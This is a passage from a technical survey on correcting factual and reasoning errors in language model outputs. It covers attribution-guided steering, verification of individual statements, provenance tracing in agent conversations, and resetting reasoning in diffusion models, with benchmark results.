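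The scores worked well here with only five points along the path, although Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found integrated gradients no better than random choice with five points. One possible reason is that a vector combines 50 sets of scores, so errors in individual scores matter less than in an explanation of a single answer.

GrAInS also works with models that read images. It lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's error rate on a hallucination test from 62.4% to 51.4%. In one example, the model had to name the objects in a picture from right to left. Nguyen and colleagues count the steered answer as correct because it got the order right, but they note that the object the model called a lid was more likely a saucer.

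### A signal from inside the model

A wrong fact early in an answer can lead the model to write more wrong facts that are consistent with it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by checking candidates before the model writes them. Their method, DESCAPE, uses a signal based on attribution to internal components rather than to the input.

They first looked for the layers that contribute most to factual answers. They switched off the feed-forward blocks in several neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The largest effect came from layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. For any candidate token, the signal is:

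δ(token) = log P(token) − log P(token with those blocks switched off)

The signal is close to zero for words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers, which depend more on these layers. Very high values were more common for false tokens than for true ones. The method therefore treats moderate values as a good sign and extreme values as a warning. Computing the signal directly would mean running the model twice at every step, so Ryu and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict it from the model's internal state and the candidate token. Each candidate then gets this score:

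score = log P(token) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + (0.3 if δ is between 0.5 and 3)

Suppose "Finland" has a signal of 5 and "Estonia" has a signal of 2. The score for "Finland" drops by 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1.0, and the score for "Estonia" rises by 0.3. "Estonia" now scores higher unless the model originally made "Finland" at least 3.7 times as probable as "Estonia". DESCAPE keeps the five best partial answers while generating, a technique called beam search, so a token that scores lower at first can still end up in the final answer if its continuation scores well.

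The results vary widely between models and benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the scores for ordinary generation, plain beam search and DESCAPE.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (share of true claims in biographies) | 47.1 / 44.9 / 67.2 | 47.0 / 48.2 / 47.9 | 40.7 / 41.4 / 40.8 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative) | 44.4 / 44.9 / 48.5 | 41.6 / 42.6 / 43.4 | 39.7 / 41.5 / 42.2 |
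| Natural Questions (exact match) | 10.1 / 7.7 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 11.1 / 8.0 / 8.0 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 35.7 / 53.6 / 39.8 | 35.2 / 41.2 / 41.2 | 48.1 / 48.4 / 49.6 |

The only large gain is on Llama's biographies, and the signal may not explain most of it. In a pilot with 100 samples, DESCAPE scored 57.8 on this benchmark without the penalty and bonus and 61.6 with them. The pilot used a different sample, but it suggests that other parts of the decoder also matter. The score on Natural Questions fell partly because DESCAPE tends to write longer answers, and exact match marks an answer wrong if it contains extra words.

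It is also unclear how much the gains depend on an accurate signal. On TruthfulQA, all three models did better with the probe's predictions than with the real signal. For Mistral, the real signal lowered the share of truthful answers from 66.3% to 60.2%, while the probe's predictions raised it to 67.6%.

DESCAPE is designed for cases where a model has stored a fact but fails to output it, not for tracing an error to the prompt. Both years in the museum example are in the prompt, so the signal may not distinguish between them.

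### Steering without attribution

If a model makes a mistake in a calculation, the prompt may contain no source to strengthen. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, MAGS, that corrects such errors without input attribution. MAGS monitors a few attention heads for signs that the reasoning is going wrong.

They generated several solutions to each training problem and kept problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. For each head, they averaged its output over the right solutions and over the wrong ones, and took the difference. The directions in which these differences varied most across problems form what they call the error subspace. While the model writes a new solution, MAGS measures how far the head's output a has moved from its average μ in right solutions, counting only movement within that subspace:

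drift = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

Here the rows of B are the error directions. If the drift exceeds a threshold, MAGS removes some or all of that movement:

new a = a − α × Bᵀ B(a − μ)

Setting α = 1 removes all the drift and leaves the rest of the head's output unchanged. This changes the information the head passes on, but not how much it attends to each token.

On the MATH-500 benchmark, MAGS raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.8% to 53.0% and that of a small Gemma 4 model from 61.4% to 64.8%. The improvement may be real, but its size is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals with and without steering overlap on all the benchmarks. The 53.0% is also the best result among the settings that Li and colleagues tried on MATH-500 itself, where weaker corrections gave between 49.2% and 50.2%.

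For neglected instructions, a simpler alternative is to make the model attend more to them. Silva, Ayed and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, raised the attention scores of instruction tokens and report that accuracy on certain instructions rose from 29.4% to 60.4%. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding the same constant b to the attention score of every instruction token before the softmax. If the instruction had a share w of a head's attention, its new share is:

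new share = w × eᵇ / (w × eᵇ + 1 − w)

With w = 5% and b = 2, the instruction's share rises to 28%, and everything else falls from 95% to 72%. According to the paper, too large a boost can suppress parts of the context that the task needs. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that attention to added instructions was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones.

Boosting attention takes less computation than Attribution-Guided Decoding because it needs no backward pass. But it strengthens whatever effect the instruction already has, so if the words "no commas" make a comma more likely, increasing attention to them may make the problem worse. Attribution can show in advance whether the instruction makes the right token more likely, and so whether a boost is worth trying. It can also help someone find a neglected source that isn't an instruction, such as sentence A.

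### Side effects on correct answers

Steering can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In tests by Li and colleagues, the small Gemma 4 model solved 56.0% of 164 programming problems without steering. An older method that applies a fixed change at every token reduced this to 46.3%, so the model failed at least 16 problems that it had solved without steering. With MAGS, the model solved 60.4%, probably in part because MAGS acts only when it detects drift. MAGS will still sometimes act on a correct solution, because its threshold is a percentile of the drift in correct solutions. If that were the 99th percentile, about one token in a hundred in those solutions would exceed it.

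GrAInS applies its vector at every token but lowers average accuracy only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama's accuracy went from 69.3% to 69.2%, while CAA, another method with fixed vectors, lowered it to 51.5%. As with context pruning, a stable average can hide new errors, so it helps to count the answers that steering changed from right to wrong.

Another way to limit the damage is to let the model write normally and choose among its outputs. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) have a reasoning model write several versions of its next sentence, then use a probe to pick the one most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. They report almost no loss of quality, and better quality than activation steering for two of the three models they steered. They tested behaviours such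 as refusing requests or flattering the user, so their results don't show whether the approach would correct factual errors.

### Access and cost

Methods that read or change a model's internal state need an open model, and most also need preparation.

| Method | Preparation | Cost while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-Guided Decoding | Mark the region | Up to five backward passes per token |
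| Context-aware decoding | Mark the text to leave out | Two forward passes per token |
| GrAInS | 50 questions with good and bad answers, about 96 seconds on one GPU | About 4% slower |
| DESCAPE | Find the layers and train a probe | About 10% slower |
| MAGS | Right and wrong solutions to many problems | A small calculation per monitored head |

Context-aware decoding needs the logits of all the likely tokens and control over which one comes next, but not the model's weights. A company's interface may offer neither the logits nor that control. Users with only a text interface can still generate several answers and keep one that passes a simple check, such as containing no commas.

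GrAInS, Attribution-Guided Decoding, DESCAPE and MAGS were all tested on models with at most about 20 billion parameters. Larger models already follow instructions better, so strengthening an instruction may help them less. The extra backward passes would also take more compute.

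## Revising the written answer and its reasoning

Steering a model or changing its prompt produces a new answer, which may contain mistakes that the old one didn't. If only one or two statements in a long answer are wrong, it can be better to keep the text and correct those. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into statements, usually sentences.
2. Find the sources of each statement.
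3. Check whether those sources support it.
4. Rewrite the statements that fail, then check them again.

Mistakes in a model's reasoning are harder to correct in this way, because the steps that follow may depend on them.

### Checking one statement at a time

ContextCite can do the second step because it can score the sources of each statement separately. For the third step, Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that led to it don't support it. Showing Llama-3-8B only those sources helped it recognise its own wrong answers, though it still missed many. In the museum example, the top source for "The museum opened in 1987" is sentence B, which gives the date of the new wing, so the statement fails the check.

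A statement can fail this check and still be true. The model may have learned the fact in training, or the prompt may contain a supporting sentence that had little influence on the answer. It is therefore worth searching the whole prompt for support before rewriting anything.

False statements can also pass a check. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect unsupported content, sorts the errors that such tools miss. These include added details, claims that are stronger or broader than the source, and real information that belongs to a different source or entity. The museum answer is an error of the last kind. The prompt contains "1987" right after "opened in", so a check that mainly compares words could easily accept the answer.

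### Linking a false statement to the text it distorts

Most citation methods leave an unsupported statement without a source, so a reader who wants to correct it has to search the whole document. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, propose error-tolerant attribution, which links false statements to the source as well. The links should include every sentence that helps a reader to judge the statement, and as few others as possible. In the ideal case, the rest of the document adds nothing:

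I(statement; rest of the document | linked sentences) = 0

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the rest of the document adds to what the linked sentences reveal about the statement.

The links fall into five categories. The table applies them to "The museum opened in 1987".

| Category | What the source contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Support for the statement | "The museum opened its doors in 1987." |
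| Contradiction | A conflicting fact | Sentence A: "The museum opened in 1962." |
| Near match | Something similar that doesn't conflict | Sentence B: "Its new wing opened in 1987." |
| Expected span | A passage where the fact should appear but doesn't | A history of the museum with no opening date |
| None | Nothing relevant | Only the sentence about the café |

For the museum answer, the links would include sentence B, which suggests where the wrong year came from, and sentence A, which gives the right one. Contrastive scores rank sentence A last, so the links provide a correction that input attribution misses. However, people or models make these links by comparing texts, without measuring what influenced the answer. A link to sentence B is therefore a reasonable guess about the cause and still needs testing.

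Ernst and colleagues had ten trained annotators link 300 machine-written summaries to their sources, dialogues and meeting transcripts averaging about 950 words. Two experts then classified the false sentences in 45 of the summaries as contradictions (11%), near matches (36%), expected spans (36%) or having no relevant source (17%). In the last two groups, which make up just over half of the errors, the source probably doesn't contain a correct version of the claim. When it doesn't, the only honest repair is to delete the claim or say that the source doesn't give the information.

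A summary sentence based on the last tenth of a document was nearly twice as likely to be false as true. In a smaller sample, 25% of the passages linked to false sentences contained an idiom, irony or other non-literal language, compared with 9% of passages linked to true sentences. Someone who can't check every statement could start with those based on the end of a document or on non-literal language.

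The links also helped people check summaries faster. Four researchers judged 76 summary sentences, once with the linked source sentences highlighted and once without. The highlights cut the average time per sentence from 108 to 76 seconds, and balanced accuracy rose slightly from 77.9% to 82.1%.

These figures are for links made by people and exclude the time spent making them. The annotators had also seen an explanation of each error before linking it, which a real user wouldn't have. When Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the links in a smaller test, checking was still 28% faster, but accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The test had only two people and 14 documents, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Automatic links may therefore make readers faster without making them better at finding errors.

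When checking statements automatically, weaker models gained most from seeing only the sentences that humans had linked to the statement. Llama-3.1-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 59.9% with the full document to 68.0% with only the linked sentences. GPT-4o's fell from 75.7% to 67.6%, presumably because it could use the surrounding text.

### Rewriting the statement

Ernst and colleagues also gave three models 20 false summary sentences to correct with as few changes as possible. The models saw the whole source, the whole source with the linked sentences highlighted, or only the linked sentences. An expert judged the results. The table shows how many of the 20 sentences each model fixed completely.

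| Model | Whole source | Linked sentences highlighted | Only linked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Llama's improvement is large even for a sample this small. Claude fixed about as many sentences with highlights as without, but the number it failed to improve at all fell from 9 to 4. Claude did worse when it saw only the linked sentences. A sensible default is to highlight the linked sentences within the full source, and to remove the other sentences only for a small model. Current models are much more capable than these and may need less help. Even the best combination left 7 of the 20 sentences at least partly wrong.

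A rewrite also has to leave the correct parts of the text alone. *PURR* (2023), an earlier method for editing false statements, uses two measures. The first is how well the evidence supports the revised text:

support = average over sentences of (the highest support that any piece of evidence gives the sentence)

The second is preservation, which it measures by how many characters must change to turn the old text into the new one. Without this measure, an editor could get a perfect score by replacing the whole answer with a sentence copied from the source.

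The museum answer shows that the two measures together aren't enough to identify the right edit. Changing "1987" to "1962" alters two characters, and sentence A supports the result. Writing "The museum's new wing opened in 1987" adds eleven characters, and sentence B supports the result equally well. Both edits are small and true, but the second no longer answers the question. An editor that sees only sentence B, the source with the most influence on the error, can hardly make any other correction. It also needs sentence A, which the model neglected, and the user's question.

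### Finding the mistake in the reasoning

Many wrong answers come from a mistake in the reasoning before them, so correcting only the final statement leaves that mistake uncorrected. By 2023, researchers had found that models asked to correct their own reasoning often turned right answers into wrong ones. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) separately tested models' ability to find mistakes and their ability to correct them.

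Tyen and colleagues found that language models generally struggled to find mistakes in reasoning, even clear-cut ones. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was and had them go back to that point, their results improved on all five reasoning tasks. This method therefore requires a way to locate the mistake. A small classifier trained on other kinds of problems did this better than a large model prompted to find mistakes.

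Those models predate today's reasoning models. The newer models that Tan and colleagues used could usually find roughly where a much weaker model's answer first went wrong, but that doesn't show whether a model can find its own mistakes.

Attribution could show which reasoning steps the final answer depended on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this thought attribution. It attributes all or part of the final response to sentences or tokens in the reasoning, along with any context in the prompt. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, using questions about short texts and opinion questions about global issues. AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the reasoning about as well as methods that ran many ablations for each answer, and better than gradients or average attention.

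These tests show that the scores identify influential steps. They don't show that the most influential step is the wrong one, because a wrong answer usually depends on correct steps too. Suppose that a user asks when the museum turned thirty, and the model reasons as follows:

1. The museum opened in 1987.
2. A thirtieth anniversary comes thirty years after the opening.
3. 1987 + 30 = 2017.

All three steps may get high scores for the answer "2017", but only the first contains a mistake, since the addition in the third is correct. Finding the mistake requires checking each influential step against what it was based on. The mistake originates in the step that is wrong even though everything it relied on was right. Here that is step 1, because the prompt gives the correct date. Attribution can shorten the list of steps to check, but a person or another model still has to judge them.

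### When the model repeats an early mistake

Long reasoning often repeats itself, which spreads the blame for an early mistake over many steps. Suppose that the reasoning mentions 1987 five times, and that any one mention is enough to make the model prefer "2017" to "1992". Removing all five lowers the logit difference by 3.5, but each method gives a single mention a much smaller score:

| Method | Score for each mention | Reason |
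|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | The other four mentions remain |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | The five share 3.5 equally |
| ContextCite, before shrinkage | about 0.2 | The other four are all missing in only 1 of 16 random subsets |

ContextCite's LASSO penalty could reduce a weight of 0.2 to zero, so a mistake that fully explains the answer might not appear in the scores. The scores also don't distinguish the first mention, where the model misread the prompt, from the four that repeat the mistake.

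The same thing happens in conversations where a model restates information from users and tools. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's customer service agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on the agent's earlier message concluding that the customer was eligible, which in turn rests on the customer's health reason and an insurance record. Ordinary attribution gave its highest score to the latest tool result, which only confirmed that the booking had been cancelled. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

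Their method, Tokengeist, traces a claim back one message at a time:

1. Score all earlier messages for their influence on the claim, and keep the top three.
2. If a message came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If it is a tool result, go to the model's request that produced it.
4. If the model wrote it, treat the message as the new text to explain and repeat the process, up to eight levels deep.
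5. At each message, drop links that are much weaker than the strongest one.

On customer service conversations, ordinary attribution with average attention or AT2 found 18% of the original sources on average, while tracing back with the same scores found 87%. A method that returns more messages can more easily find the sources, so it also matters whether the links between messages are right. With AT2 on Qwen2.5-7B, tracing back raised the F1 for these links from 19.1% to 62.8%, but many links were still missing or wrong.

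The reference answers for these tests are also uncertain, because language models wrote them and people reviewed only a sample. These answers identify a plausible source for each piece of information, which may not be the source that influenced the model. Still, Tang and colleagues report that the method makes it much easier to see where a wrong value entered a conversation.

Tokengeist works with whole messages and leaves tracing between smaller pieces of text to future work. For a mistake inside one long stretch of reasoning, attribution graphs that link individual tokens are closer to what one needs. In both cases, one traces the wrong value back from the answer to a step that contains it but didn't copy it from an earlier step.

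### Removing reasoning that the model ignores

Sometimes the reasoning contains the right steps along with false starts that distract the model. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, try to remove the false starts while the model is still reasoning. At regular intervals, every 200 tokens for one of their models, they do the following:

1. Tell the model that time is up and that it should summarise its reasoning in one sentence, and add the marker that normally ends the reasoning.
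2. Measure how much attention the marker pays to each earlier reasoning token.
3. Divide the reasoning into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and average the scores in each step.
4. Delete a fixed number of tokens from the model's working memory, starting with the steps that received the least attention.
5. Remove the added instruction and let the model continue.

The table shows the accuracy of two small reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks. The averages cover these four and two others.

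| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | With pruning | Llama3.1-8B | With pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Average of six | 57.9% | 63.4% | 52.6% | 55.9% |

The averages give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. The two AIME sets have 30 problems each, and the AMC set has 40. Qwen solved ten more of these 100 problems with pruning, and those ten account for over 90% of the rise in its average. Choi and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness and used one fixed seed, so another seed might give a noticeably different result.

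It is also unclear how much the attention scores contributed. Deleting random tokens raised Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.3% to 33.3%, a gain of three problems, compared with four for the full method. On AIME 2024, random deletion made no difference, while the full method solved three more problems.

Like context pruning, this method can remove clutter but will probably keep a mistake that the answer depends on. The deleted tokens may also still have some influence, because the model had already read them when it wrote the later steps.

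### Resetting part of the reasoning

If attribution could identify the few reasoning tokens that keep a wrong answer in place, one could replace only those. Liao and Li (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the State* on diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. The test is easy to run on these models because one can blank out any tokens and let the model fill them in again.

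The researchers used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA. The models answered each HotpotQA question in 32 rounds, writing some reasoning and then an answer. At round 20, the researchers inserted either new evidence, which was correct or false, or a message that the evidence was missing. At round 24, they blanked out either the answer alone or the answer and all the reasoning, then let the model finish.

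On 150 multiple-choice questions with correct evidence, the models got 41.3% right when nothing was blanked out, 55.6% after an answer reset and 96.7% after a full reset. The old reasoning evidently led the models back to the old answer even when they had the correct evidence. A full reset without useful evidence gave only 33.6% accuracy, so rewriting the reasoning did not help by itself.

A full reset makes the model follow whatever evidence it has. When the evidence was false, the models gave the false answer 90.0% of the time after a full reset.

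When Liao and Li removed the answer choices and had the models write short answers to 100 new questions, the effect depended on the model. The table gives the share of exact matches with correct evidence. In the last column, the model started over with the evidence in its prompt.

| Model | Answer reset | Full reset | New start with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| LLaDA | 8% | 54% | 57% |
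| iLLaDA | 4% | 67% | 70% |

Resetting the answer was enough for Dream. The other two models needed new reasoning, and starting from scratch worked about as well as a full reset.

To confirm that the content of the reasoning was responsible, Liao and Li took reasoning written with one kind of evidence, correct or false, and inserted it into runs with the other kind. Reasoning based on false evidence lowered accuracy in runs with correct evidence from 70.4% to 54.0%, while reasoning based on correct evidence raised accuracy in runs with false evidence from 29.1% to 48.2%. The inserted reasoning shifted answers towards its conclusion much more than the same tokens in random order did.

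They then used attribution to look for a smaller repair, with Dream and LLaDA on 50 multiple-choice questions. With the answer blanked out, they removed each reasoning token in turn and measured how the probability of the old answer changed:

score(token) = | log P(old answer | all the reasoning) − log P(old answer | reasoning without the token) |

This is leave-one-out applied to the model's own reasoning. They reset the highest-scoring tokens together with the answer, and compared the result with resetting the same number of random tokens. Resetting the top half gave an accuracy 16.8 percentage points higher than random choice, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.0 to 25.2. Resetting the smallest set that held 80% of the total score gave an advantage of 18.2 points, with an interval of 11.0 to 26.0. The scores therefore did find tokens that mattered, but resetting those tokens repaired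 far fewer answers than a full reset:

| Tokens reset | Accuracy with correct evidence |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% |
| Answer and the tokens holding 80% of the score | 65% |
| Answer and the top 75% of reasoning tokens | 70% |
| Answer and all the reasoning | 99% |

The quarter of the reasoning that remained after the reset was often enough to bring back a wrong answer. One likely reason is that leave-one-out gives low scores to tokens that repeat each other, so several copies of the old conclusion could remain. The model also fills the blanks based on the remaining tokens, so it may write the old ones again. In addition, the score ignores the sign of each effect, so some of the reset tokens may have made the old answer less likely. Liao and Li suggest looking at how tokens act together, but haven't tested a method that does so.

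The direction of the attribution mattered too, because repairing an answer requires knowing how the reasoning affects it. Liao and Li also tested the reverse by blanking out the answer and measuring how the probability of each reasoning token changed. Tokens ranked this way were no better than random ones. The top quarters of the two rankings shared only 30% of their tokens, when chance would give 25%.

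Like a full reset, a partial reset made answers more likely to follow false evidence. When the new evidence was false, resetting the top half of the reasoning raised the share of answers that followed it from 30% to 75%. One should therefore check that new evidence is correct before resetting any reasoning.

### When to patch and when to regenerate

Most language models write from left to right, which makes it simpler to choose what to keep than it is with diffusion models. The model generated everything before the first error without that error in its input, so this text can usually stay. Anything after the error may depend on it, so the main task is to check whether it does.

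If nothing later depends on the wrong statement, patching it is enough. In "The museum opened in 1987. The café closes at five", one can change the year and leave the second sentence alone. Patching is also safer for a long text that someone has already checked, because it leaves the rest unchanged.

If later text depends on an error, correcting only the error can create a contradiction. Changing 1987 to 1962 in "The museum opened in 1987 and turned thirty in 2017" gives a museum that turned thirty 55 years after it opened. Here it is better to write "1962" and let the model continue from there. When the dependence isn't obvious, one can change the year and recompute the probability of the text that follows. If the probability of "2017" falls sharply, the model based it on the wrong year, and everything after the corrected year needs to be regenerated. This check takes one extra forward pass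 and avoids having to divide the attribution among repeated statements.

An error in the reasoning nearly always requires regenerating the text that follows, because the reasoning is there to support that text. The diffusion experiment suggests that removing only the most influential tokens often leaves enough for the model to produce the old answer again. Cutting everything after the first error is less selective, but it removes every later repetition of the error without anyone having to find each one.

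Before regenerating the answer, one also has to write in the correct token, reword the misleading source or add the missing evidence. If the model continues from the same words, it will write "1987" again if it always picks its most likely token. If it samples between the two years with a logit difference of 2, it will still choose "1987" about 88% of the time.

Many companies don't let users edit a model's reasoning or continue from the middle of it. Those users can start a new conversation with a corrected prompt, so the old reasoning can't lead the model back to the old answer. The new answer needs the same statement-by-statement check as the first.
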